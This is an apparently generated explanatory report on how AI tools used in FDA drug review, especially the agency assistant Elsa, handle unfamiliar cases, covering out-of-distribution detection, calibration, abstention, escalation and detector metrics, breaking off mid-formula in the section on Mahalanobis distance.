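# Unfamiliar Cases in AI-Assisted Drug Review: Detection, Abstention and Escalation

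## AI in drug review and what counts as an unfamiliar case

In drug review, a government agency decides whether a company may test a medicine in people, sell it, and keep selling it. In the United States, this agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its reviewers and the companies they regulate now use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as summarising documents and predicting whether a compound is toxic. Developers build these systems from past cases. When a medicine differs from those cases, a system may flag its answer as unreliable, or it may give the answer with its usual confidence. A reviewer who cannot tell whether the answer is reliable can be worse off than one without the system.

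### From trial application to safety monitoring

A company, which the FDA calls the sponsor, first studies its product in the laboratory, in animals or by computer. To begin testing in people, it files an investigational new drug application (IND). If the trials go well, it applies to sell the product, using a new drug application for a conventional drug or a biologics license application for a biological product, such as a vaccine or a gene therapy. The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations. Regulators long took this to mean two trials, and in 1997 Congress explicitly allowed one trial with confirmatory evidence, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026). A treatment for a rare disease can therefore reach the market after few patients have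 received it in trials.

After approval, sponsors must keep collecting and reporting adverse events, and the FDA runs its own surveillance through the Sentinel System, which draws on health records and insurance claims for more than 100 million people (Lee, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Methodological and regulatory considerations for causal AI in drug development*). Gene therapy manufacturers must also check potency from the first IND through approval and into post-market verification, because every batch has to work as intended (RTTNews, 2026, *FDA Issues Final Guidance For Cell And Gene Therapy Manufacturers*).

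AI is used at each of these stages. The FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) received over 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and by early 2026 Lee and colleagues put the total above 800. Most are in oncology, an FDA official said at a meeting covered by RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. The agency therefore has the most experience with AI in cancer submissions.

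Toxicity prediction happens in the early, nonclinical stage. The review *New approach methodologies in nanomedicine* cites a CDER count of alternatives to animal testing over 15 years of applications, in which computer methods made up 49% and cell-based methods 44%. The FDA has since moved to include computer modelling in its definition of nonclinical testing. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), the rule takes effect on 4 February 2027 unless significant adverse comments lead the agency to withdraw it. Once a product is on the market, companies use AI to find, assess and process adverse event reports. Summarising happens at every stage, since each produces more text than a reviewer can comfortably read.

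### The regulator's own tools and the sponsor's models

Some of these systems belong to the FDA, whose staff have an agency-wide assistant called Elsa. Elsa is a large language model, a system that generates text by predicting which words come next. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, describes it as support for tasks such as writing and summarising reports. The agency also announced plans to extend AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task in sequence, to premarket reviews and inspections. Bilodeau cites a Bipartisan Policy Center finding that the number of AI uses the FDA reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025. Since 16 November 2026, under Executive Order 14434, the FDA (2026) has used "super intelligence (SI)" instead of "AI" on its hub page for the subject, but this report keeps "AI". The agency says its staff use these tools in an "assistive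 capacity" for reviews, inspections and investigations, as quoted in National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026).

The output of a sponsor's model, by contrast, is part of the evidence. The main document on such models is FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The agency asks a sponsor to state the question the model addresses and then its context of use, meaning the model's specific role and scope in answering that question. The sponsor next rates the model's risk, which combines the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence with the consequence of a wrong decision.

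In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after dosing. The sponsor proposes using a model to identify low-risk participants from baseline characteristics and lab values so they can go home. The choice would depend only on the model, and a mistake could leave someone without treatment during the reaction. The FDA rates both the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision as high, so the model risk is high. It contrasts this with a camera system that checks how full vials are. A wrong fill level also matters a great deal, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from each batch, and the agency rates that model's risk as medium.

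The guidance excludes drug discovery and "operational efficiencies", such as drafting a submission, that do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) reports that it was still a draft in September 2026. The FDA addressed it to sponsors and other interested parties rather than to its own reviewers. This distinction matters for unfamiliar cases because a sponsor's model comes with a stated question, a description of its training data and a set of test cases, so a reviewer can at least ask whether a new case resembles them. A general assistant has no context of use until somebody writes one, and a reviewer can type almost anything into it.

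In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used an AI tool to generate product specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. According to Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026), when inspectors found gaps in process validation, company representatives allegedly explained that the tool had not flagged the requirements. If that account is right, they took the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was missing.

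### Three kinds of novelty

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source or population than the data used to train or calibrate a model. The FDA discusses this problem as data drift, in which a model's performance may change over time or between settings because new inputs differ from the training data. Data drift covers situations that need different remedies, and some notation helps distinguish them. Let *x* be the model's input, such as a molecular structure or the text of a report, and *y* the outcome it predicts. The training data reflect how often each kind of input occurs, *p(x)*, and how the outcome depends on the input, *p(y|x)*.

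In covariate shift the inputs look different while the dependence stays the same: *p(x)* changes and *p(y|x)* does not. Suppose a toxicity model learned from several thousand small molecules, and a sponsor gives it a compound with a boron-containing ring that almost none of them had. The chemistry by which compounds damage cells is what it always was. The model has hardly any examples in that region, though, and its answer there is an extrapolation. (Toxicologists call the range of chemicals for which a model's predictions are reliable its applicability domain.)

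A new case can also belong to a category that the training data did not contain. Suppose developers trained a classifier to sort adverse event reports into 20 types of reaction. It then receives a report of an immune reaction to an adeno-associated virus (AAV) vector, a virus altered to carry a gene into a patient's cells, and none of the 20 types fits. A standard classifier divides all its probability among the 20 types, so it will assign the report to one of them, perhaps infection. The score may be high, because infections and immune reactions to the vector can both cause fever and abnormal blood counts.

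Inputs can also look familiar when their relation to the outcome has changed, which statisticians call concept shift. In this case, *p(y|x)* changes but *p(x)* can stay the same. Suppose Drug A's sponsor switches to a formulation that releases the drug faster. The new participants have the same ages and lab values as the old ones, but values that used to go with a low risk of the reaction now go with a higher one. The model can't detect this change from its inputs because they don't include the formulation.

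Comparing inputs therefore cannot catch every unfamiliar case, however refined the method. It can catch the boron compound, and it may catch the AAV report if the wording is unusual enough, but it cannot catch the new formulation. That case comes to light only if someone follows outcomes, or knows about the change and asks how it affects the model. The FDA recommends continuous monitoring of a model's performance, with triggers for retesting, and uses manufacturing as its example. Monitoring works well in manufacturing because a fill volume can be measured the same day. When a harm takes years to appear, monitoring cannot detect it in the meantime.

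Novelty is different from OOD. A product or case is novel when existing data and precedents do not cover it, whether or not a model's input looks unusual. The reformulated Drug A is novel, although its inputs look ordinary. Conversely, a badly scanned report on a foreign form may be far from anything in the training data even though it concerns a rash from a drug that doctors have prescribed for fifty years. A detector that responds to appearance would flag the scan and miss the new formulation.

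### Why a language model has no clear training distribution

These definitions are workable for a toxicity model, because someone can list the compounds it was trained on. They are harder to apply to a language model. Its developers train it on much of the public web, then adjust it with further examples of how to answer, and often do not publish a full account of either. The FDA asks sponsors who use a pre-trained model to specify the dataset behind it and how they or others developed or obtained the model. A sponsor who licenses a commercial language model may not have that information.

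Full disclosure of the training data would not settle the matter either. The data contains so much text that almost any sentence in a submission resembles something in it. A summary of a first-of-its-kind gene therapy uses the same headings, kinds of statistics and stock phrases as other summaries, and only the combination of facts is new. Similar wording is therefore poor evidence that the model has met the substance. Literal absence from the training data is no better as a test. Baser reports the FDA's statement that Elsa does not train on data submitted by regulated companies. Every confidential submission is then new text to the model, whether it covers the tenth version of an old blood-pressure pill or the first treatment of its kind, so this test cannot pick out the cases that need an expert.

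Retrieval further complicates what counts as an unfamiliar case. Software finds documents and gives them to the language model as the basis for its answer, so the input includes both the question and the retrieved documents. The document collection can change from week to week even if the model doesn't. With the right document, the model can answer a question about a product that postdates its training. But if the collection has nothing on a new therapy, the search may return documents about the closest older product. These can look relevant, which hides the gap and gives the model a plausible basis for a wrong answer.

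The set of cases on which someone has checked the tool for the task is a more usable reference point than its training distribution. If reviewers tested an assistant only on 300 summaries of small-molecule trials, its accuracy on gene therapies is unknown, whatever its developers trained it on. This approach is also closer to what the FDA asks of sponsors, which is that test data be applicable to the context of use.

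### Confidence, calibration and the decision not to answer

Confidence is the number a model attaches to an answer, such as a 90% probability that a compound is toxic. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the observed rate of correct answers. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. (The FDA's draft uses "calibration" differently, to mean a fine adjustment of a trained model's output.) Calibration always depends on the population of cases. A model can be well calibrated on small molecules and badly overconfident on peptides, and a check on small molecules will not reveal the overconfidence.

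A model's low confidence can come from noise or from too little relevant data. Noise, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty, is variation that remains however much data anyone collects. If a laboratory test gives a positive result for the same compound only half the time, no model can predict the next result better than a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the model was trained on too few similar cases, and more data would help reduce it. Both can produce a figure of 50%, but a reviewer should respond to them differently, perhaps by repeating the test in the first case and by commissioning new studies or calling in a specialist in the second. The FDA asks sponsors how they estimated the uncertainty of a model's predictions and suggests that repeatability studies may help quantify it. Such studies help measure noise but reveal little about epistemic uncertainty, since a model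 can repeatedly give the same wrong answer.

Abstention means that a system declines to answer or reports that it cannot answer reliably. Developers usually implement it through selective prediction, in which they set a confidence threshold and the system answers only the cases above it. The share of cases it answers is its coverage. What happens to a declined case depends on the surrounding procedure. For Drug A, a participant whose case the system declined could stay in hospital for the 24 hours. Elsewhere the case may need escalation, which means passing it to a person or body with more expertise or authority under a rule fixed beforehand.

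Suppose a model makes 100 predictions and gets 20 wrong, an error rate of 20%. If it declines the 20 cases where its confidence is lowest, and 12 of the 20 errors are among them, it answers 80 cases and gets 8 wrong. Its error rate falls to 10% at 80% coverage, but people must handle the 20 declined cases, including 8 that the model would have gotten right.

All of this gain comes from the ranking. If the system had declined 20 cases at random, it would have removed 4 errors on average and left 16 in the remaining 80, which is still a 20% error rate. A model can be well calibrated and still not provide this ranking. For example, a model that gives all 100 cases a confidence of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which cases to decline.

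If 16 of the same 20 errors instead fall on unfamiliar cases to which the model gives its highest confidence, at most 4 errors can be among the 20 cases it declines. Even if it declines all 4, 16 errors remain in 80 answers, so the error rate is still 20%. A stricter threshold would then raise the error rate, because the system would discard more correct answers while keeping the confident errors.

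| Where the errors lie | Cases declined | Cases answered | Errors among answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 12 of 20 among the least confident | 20 | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| 16 of 20 among the most confident | 20 | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| 16 of 20 among the most confident | 50 | 50 | 16 | 32% |

Outside observers might not notice confident errors. These errors do not lower coverage, so the share of declined cases looks normal to a supervisor who tracks it. For Drug A, they would involve the participants whom the model clears to go home with the highest confidence.

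## The FDA's assistant Elsa

Elsa is a general assistant that receives questions about both familiar generic drugs and entirely new therapies. A question about a new therapy reaches an expert only if Elsa flags its answer as unreliable or an employee notices the problem. The agency has described Elsa's features in several announcements but has published very little about how often its answers are right.

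### From launch to Elsa 4.0

The FDA announced its first AI-assisted scientific review on 8 May 2025, and Commissioner Marty Makary pledged that all FDA centers would use the AI tool by 30 June, according to Law360. RAPS noted that the agency did not specify which products or tasks its pilot had involved. The FDA launched the tool, called Elsa, on 2 June, four weeks early. *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026) describes Elsa as a retrieval system that the consulting firm Deloitte developed from an earlier tool, CDER-GPT. Its language model was Anthropic's Claude.

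Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025) listed summarizing adverse events for drug safety profiles and generating code for databases as tasks for Elsa, and the FDA said it was already using the tool to speed up clinical protocol reviews and identify inspection targets. Mistakes are easier to notice in code than in summaries, because faulty code often stops with an error message, while a summary that leaves out a serious adverse event can read as well as a complete one. RAPS (2025) reported that some staff noticed the model's training data ended in April 2024. Information on later products could therefore come only from documents that someone supplied.

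In December 2025 the FDA made AI agents available for more complex work, including premarket reviews, "review validation" and post-market surveillance. Staff could choose whether to use them, according to PharmTech (2025). An agent that validates a review is useful only if it can catch errors that an earlier tool made. If both run on the same model and search the same documents, they may make the same mistakes.

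Elsa's underlying model then changed for political reasons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Chew and Yang reported in March that Google's Gemini, already available within Elsa, was about to become its main model. Athni (2026) confirms the change in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*. On 6 May, the FDA (2026) launched Elsa 4.0, which can generate documents and charts, turn scanned pages into searchable text and run custom agents. The agency also introduced HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data), a platform that combines more than 40 sources of application and submission data.

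### Elsa on top of the agency's data

The FDA has begun to connect Elsa to HALO so that staff can query the agency's data directly. Before that, an employee who wanted Elsa to work on a submission had to upload the documents to each chat. Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, said, "Now, Elsa sits on top of our data." A typical retrieval system ranks stored passages by their similarity to the question and gives the language model only the top few.

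A reviewer who had to collect documents on a new AAV vector by hand would find out that the archive held none. With a ranked search, the reviewer is less likely to notice the gap, because the search would still return the closest older documents unless its designers set a minimum similarity. The FDA's release does not mention such a minimum.

Athni warns that on a shared platform, an error in retrieval or synthesis can spread through the review process instead of staying in one query. Suppose HALO holds a scanned animal study of an older vector, and the text conversion turns a dose of 10¹⁴ vector particles per kilogram into 10¹³. Elsa gives a reviewer the wrong dose with a correct link to the study. The reviewer's summary goes into a safety memo, and an agent checking the memo finds the same figure in HALO. The summary, the memo and the agent's check agree only because they all depend on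 the same misread exponent. If the reviewer had uploaded the scan to a single chat instead, the mistake would have been less likely to reach anyone else.

Errors in synthesis, where the model combines correct passages wrongly, accumulate over the steps of a task. If an agent gets each of five steps right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole task right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Athni adds that finding and correcting such errors could make reviews longer.

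HALO does not give every user access to every file. Officials described its data as segmented by center, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026). Segmentation limits how far an error can spread, but also what a search can find. Gene therapies go to the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER), while CDER reviews most conventional drugs, so evidence about an ingredient used in both kinds of product might sit in the other center's data. The FDA is also legally barred from using one company's application to inform its review of another's, as Skadden (2026) points out. The closest precedent for a new vector may therefore be in a confidential file that the reviewer has no right to use. There are good reasons for that rule, but a reviewer who does not know what the search left out could wrongly conclude that no relevant evidence exists.

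### Invented studies and real citations

In July 2025 CNN reported on interviews with six current and former FDA employees. Some found Elsa helpful for meeting notes and summaries. Three said that it made up studies, according to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, and employees also said it misrepresented research. Employees who asked basic questions, such as how many drugs of a certain class were approved for children, got confident wrong answers. One employee told CNN, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," as quoted in Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). Elsa also could not access many of the documents relevant to a review, according to a CNN summary on NBC Palm Springs (2025).

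These accounts come from a handful of people and concern an early version, so they do not give an error rate. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told Engadget that CNN had taken the FDA's information out of context and led with "disgruntled former employees" and sources who had never used the current version. The FDA did not answer when Gizmodo asked whether anything in CNN's report was inaccurate.

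A month earlier, Walsh had told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate" because its design forces citations when staff work on documents. A language model hallucinates when it presents made-up content as fact. Walsh later clarified to RAPS that he meant Elsa when used with document libraries, and said that without them it could hallucinate "just like any other large language model". CNN's report contained a similar admission. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* attributes it to Walsh, while Gizmodo attributes it to Makary.

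Even the narrower claim is too strong, because an answer can cite a real document and still be wrong. For example, a model can cite a real trial but misreport its result. Citations also cannot prove that a list is complete. If Elsa answers the question about children's drugs with ten real labels, a reader cannot tell from those labels whether the search missed an eleventh. Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School made the related point in BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* that, on complex tasks, retrieval might reduce hallucinations overall but make the remaining ones harder to spot.

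A cited document may be accurate and still not apply to a new product. Suppose a sponsor has redesigned the protein shell of an AAV vector so that it reaches the heart, and a reviewer asks Elsa how long patients need liver tests after treatment. HALO holds only documents on older vectors, which recommend three months. Elsa answers "three months" and cites them accurately. The reviewer opens the citation and finds the figure, but this does not show whether three months of liver tests is a suitable precaution for the new vector. To judge that, the reviewer needs data on the new shell, or an expert who knows that there are none.

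A large body of older literature can make this worse. According to Skadden, the FDA's Steven Musser said at a conference in May 2026 that an AI tool may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without assessing the quality of the studies. If the 100 papers concern older vectors and the three concern the new kind, the three may be the only relevant evidence. Skadden adds that answers can vary from one query to the next.

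### What is public about Elsa's reliability

The FDA's release on Elsa 4.0 lists eight new features. None of them shows users how uncertain an answer is, makes Elsa decline a question or flags a product as novel. Elsa may have such functions that the release omits, or its developers may have instructed the model to report when a search finds nothing, but outsiders cannot tell. The safeguards Walsh described to RAPS were citations, training, guidance and pop-up messages that remind staff to verify Elsa's output, but a general reminder does not help a reviewer decide which answers to doubt.

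According to Skadden, the FDA has an automated framework called REN Bench for validating language model outputs against its own datasets. Skadden gives no results and does not name the products in those datasets. The mix of products matters because a test drawn from past applications would contain mostly familiar ones. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, a tool that got all 950 about small molecules right and all 50 about gene therapies wrong would score 95%, and only a separate score for gene therapies would reveal the problem.

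The accuracy figures that officials have given concern public records requests. AI-assisted redaction at the FDA reached 98% accuracy, according to Skadden, and HHS reported an error rate below 5% in its own pilot for processing such requests, according to MeriTalk's *HHS Launches Searchable Records Portal, Tests AI for FOIA Reviews*. Neither figure measures how well Elsa reads a toxicity study. FDA's *Large Language Models for Interrogating Drug Labels* (2026) presents a benchmark by CDER's Office of Generic Drugs and outside researchers for language models that answer questions about drug labels. This task is closer to a reviewer's work, but the FDA approves a label along with the product, so such a test leaves out therapies still under review. In May 2026, Hogan Lovells still considered it unclear to what extent Elsa might invent citations or misrepresent findings.

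### Why a threshold does not survive a change of model

If Elsa had a confidence threshold, the move from Claude to Gemini would have made that threshold invalid until someone tested it again. Suppose a team tests the old model on 1,000 review questions and decides to send answers with a confidence below 0.8 to a specialist. If the developers then replace the model and keep the threshold, the 0.8 figure is still based on tests of the old model.

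| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among all 1,000 | 150 | 120 |
| Answers at or above 0.8 | 800 | 950 |
| Wrong answers at or above 0.8 | 40 | 114 |
| Error rate at or above 0.8 | 5% | 12% |
| Answers sent to a specialist | 200 | 50 |

The new model makes fewer mistakes overall, but almost three times as many mistakes reach reviewers without a warning. The specialists also receive only a quarter as many cases, which a manager might take for an improvement. The team would have to repeat the test and look for a new threshold. It might not find a useful one, because in this example the new model is wrong on 12% of answers both above and below 0.8 confidence, so its confidence does not separate good answers from bad ones.

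A novelty flag based on retrieval could fail in the same way. Developers might set it to warn the reviewer when no stored passage has a similarity score above 0.75 with the question. The similarity score depends on an embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers that software can compare. A different embedding model can score the same two texts differently, so with the same threshold the flag may appear constantly or never.

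Chew and Yang write that Elsa's embedding models, document databases and prompt templates were tuned to Claude, and that the FDA would have to revalidate the entire retrieval process. They are lawyers who advise companies, and they wrote before the change of model was complete, so they could warn of the risk but not report what the FDA did. Elsa 4.0 appeared 68 days after the president's order. The hosting seems to have changed as well, since Axios reports that the first version ran in Amazon's government cloud and the FDA says Elsa 4.0 runs in Google's, although Athni writes that Elsa was in Google's from the start. The FDA's release does not compare Elsa's answers before and after the change of model.

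### Can staff verify everything?

The FDA responds to concerns about errors by saying that "human subject matter experts verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". If they do so every time, this is a strong safeguard because an expert could catch a wrong answer about a new therapy even when Elsa gave no warning. The release does not say how long the checking takes or how often staff correct an answer.

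According to BioSpace, Makary said a reviewer had told him that a task that used to take two to three days now took six minutes. Either the six minutes did not include checking, or the reviewer checked far less material than before. CNN raised the same problem with a one-paragraph summary of a 20-page paper. As Gizmodo explains, the only way to know whether the summary missed something is to read the paper.

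The number of answers to check has probably grown. About 6,000 employees used Elsa each week in June 2025, according to Walsh. By December the FDA reported that more than 70% of staff used it voluntarily. In April 2026 Walsh said more than 80% of staff used generative AI, up from about 1% in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told Congress the same month that over 90% of reviewers were using AI tools. These figures measure different things and come from officials who promoted the technology, but they all suggest heavy use.

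The agency also lost many of the people who could do the checking. HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began to rehire some of them in May, according to Athni. A year later Makary spoke of hiring back up to 3,000 scientists. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes the agency as still rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions in November 2026. Vijay Kumar, the head of the office that reviews gene and cell therapies, left in the summer. *Top FDA gene and cell therapy regulator to step down* (Gardner, 2026) reported that Karim Mikhail, then acting director of CBER, would also oversee the office. One person would therefore fill two levels of management to which a reviewer might escalate a doubt about a gene therapy.

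Responsibility for Elsa was also unclear for part of the year. Makary and Walsh both left in May, and the June issue of Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, said that Walsh's post "now seems rudderless". Sridhar Mantha, the acting chief information officer, had left by late July, when Tala Fakhouri, a regulatory strategist, told Bilodeau that the leadership and governance structure for agency-wide AI was unclear. The FDA has since partly addressed this. In September it made Jared Seehafer its first deputy commissioner for technology and AI and made Mikhail's appointment permanent, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*. By November it had set up two councils to oversee its use of AI, according to National Law Review.

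The FDA's leadership remains unsettled. Acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas submitted his resignation, effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). The White House had withdrawn its nominee for the permanent post in November, and Sara Brenner will lead the agency as acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

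None of this proves that reviewers skip their checks, and a careful reviewer can verify an answer regardless of who is commissioner. But heavy use and a depleted staff make it harder to accept, without data, the FDA's claim that experts verify everything, especially as people tend to trust AI systems. The agency could test this by having a second reviewer recheck a random sample of Elsa's answers against the original documents and publishing the results, with separate results for new types of product.

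### What the FDA asks of sponsors

The agency asks for much more when a sponsor's model produces evidence for an application. Its draft guidance of January 2025 sets out seven steps for the sponsor:

1. Define the question that the model addresses.
2. Define the model's context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan to establish the credibility of the model's output in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
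6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

In the plan, the sponsor describes the model, the data used to develop it and the training method, and explains how it will test the model on independent data that suit the context of use. The FDA encourages sponsors to discuss the plan with the agency before carrying it out. If the results are too weak for the level of risk, the sponsor can add other evidence to rely less on the model, test more rigorously, add controls or change the modelling approach. It can also narrow the context of use or decide not to use the model for that purpose.

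Applying the third step to Elsa would show why the word "assistive" is little help in judging its risk. A reviewer might ask Elsa whether an application reports any deaths from liver failure. Elsa's summary has little influence on the decision if the reviewer reads the full safety section anyway. But if the reviewer skips the tables because of the summary, its influence is high, and so is the consequence of a mistake. The risk therefore depends on how reviewers work, which the FDA could specify in a written context of use.

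The FDA's draft guidance covers neither Elsa nor the tools that sponsors use for drafting. A sponsor can therefore use one language model to write a summary, and a reviewer can use another to condense it, without a credibility assessment of either. A drafting tool that left out a fatal reaction would arguably lose its exemption, because the omission could affect patient safety, but someone would first have to notice the omission. Even if the FDA finalises the draft, its guidance is usually not binding.

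In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten principles of good AI practice in drug development. They call for a clear context of use, validation in proportion to risk, and regular monitoring, including for data drift. Users should get plain information about a system's performance and limitations, and tests should cover the complete system, including how people interact with the AI. By that standard, measuring only the accuracy of Elsa's answers would not be enough, because a reviewer may miss errors in them or reject correct ones. The principles are not binding, and they too concern mainly the companies that develop and sell medicines.

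In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA's device center lists limited visibility into another company's underlying model among the possible risks, according to the September issue of Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). The center is considering whether manufacturers should periodically repeat benchmark tests, have clinicians review samples of the output and watch for declining performance after a device reaches the market. Repeating a benchmark test could also show whether Elsa's answers became better or worse after the switch to Gemini.

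## Neural networks that are confident on unfamiliar inputs

A confidence threshold for an assistant like Elsa would help only if the model became less confident on unfamiliar questions. Researchers first tested for this in image classification, where the experiment is easy to set up. When a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles is given photographs of house numbers, its confidence often stays high.

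### How scores become confidence

An image classifier computes a score for each class it can name. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

*p*ₖ = exp(*f*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

Here *f*ₖ is the score for class *k*, and the sum runs over all classes. With two classes and scores of 2 and 1, the first class gets a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Multiplying both scores by five raises this to 99.3%, because softmax depends on the difference between the scores, which grows from 1 to 5.

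Anything that enlarges a network's scores can therefore raise its confidence without adding evidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, which gave an average probability of 91% to whichever digit it chose.

### Why distance from the training data can raise confidence

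Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that high confidence on unfamiliar inputs is more than an occasional accident. A ReLU network replaces negative intermediate results with zero. It divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

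The proof multiplies almost any input *x* by a growing number α. Once α is large enough, the scaled input stays in one region. The gap between the highest score and the others then widens roughly in proportion to α, and softmax turns this into a confidence that approaches 100%. This is what happened above when scores of 2 and 1 became 10 and 5.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same linear part in a region, which Hein and colleagues expect to be true of practically any normally trained network. Dividing all scores by a fixed number, a common way to improve calibration, does not prevent the effect, because a larger α cancels the division. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because it needs inputs that can grow without limit and pixel brightness is bounded. A numerical input such as molecular weight has no fixed upper limit, so a toxicity model that uses one fits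 the theorem's assumptions more closely.

Researchers multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks, the median multiplier was 8.1. When they then forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, the network still gave 99.9% of the images a confidence above 95%.

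Radial basis function networks, by contrast, compute their scores from the distance between an input and the training examples, and far from all examples they give every class about the same probability. Hein and colleagues proved this too, and described obtaining a similar guarantee for neural networks as an important open problem.

### How to score a detector

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags those whose scores pass a threshold. Researchers usually summarize its quality with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives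 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector more often scores the familiar input as the more unfamiliar of the two.

Because AUROC depends only on ranking, it can be high even when the confidence is absurd. The AUROC was 0.90 for the noise images with 91% confidence, because most real digits had even higher confidence. AUROC also averages over thresholds, which hides how the detector performs at the one threshold a user has to choose. The false alarm rate at 95% detection is more practical. It is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs.

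Many papers use the label "FPR@95" for a different quantity, the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. This is the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate. Hein and colleagues report this version. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test images and 80.0% on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Although the AUROC was 0.85, the detector missed 78% of the house numbers at a 5% false alarm rate.

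They reduced this to 12% by training the network to give low confidence on noise images, including noise altered to produce high confidence. The same training didn't lower the miss rate on CIFAR-100, which stayed at 71%. Its photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10 but show other classes of objects. Researchers call such cases near-OOD, and a new vector among older vectors would probably be one.

### Four detectors and what each one misses

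**Maximum softmax probability.** Hendrycks and Gimpel used the network's confidence itself:

*s*(*x*) = maxₖ *p*ₖ(*x*)

A network's confidence measures how clearly it prefers one known class to the others, so low confidence makes an input suspect. On photographs of scenes, a CIFAR-10 network reached an AUROC of 0.95. Results on text were more uneven. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper articles had an AUROC of only 0.61 on blog posts, where its average confidence was 93%.

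Treating low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity misses any new input that strongly resembles one class. It also flags familiar inputs that are ambiguous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary ImageNet photographs that show several objects with photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Confidence and related measures separated the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In drug review, an adverse event report that mentions both a rash and a fever could look as unfamiliar as a report of a reaction nobody has described.

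**Energy.** Softmax discards the overall size of the scores, since 10 and 9 give the same 73% as 2 and 1. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) keeps it by using the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

*E*(*x*) = −log Σₖ exp(*f*ₖ(*x*))

(A fuller version also divides the scores by a temperature, set to 1 here.) An input that produces stronger scores has lower energy, so the detector treats it as more familiar.

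| Scores | Softmax for the first class | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 73.1% | −2.31 |
| 10 and 9 | 73.1% | −10.31 |
| 10 and 5 | 99.3% | −10.01 |

Energy separates the first two rows, which softmax cannot do. An image with nothing recognisable in it may produce weak scores for every class, and energy can identify it as unfamiliar even if one score is slightly higher than the rest. But if an unfamiliar input produces large scores, as in the last row, it appears familiar on both measures.

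**Mahalanobis distance.** Instead of the final scores, this detector uses the features, the list of numbers *h*(*x*) that the network computes just before them. From the training images, developers calculate the average features μₖ of each class and a covariance matrix *S*, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. They then measure the distance to the nearest class:

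*M*(*x*) = minₖ (*h*(*x*) − μₖ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − μₖ)

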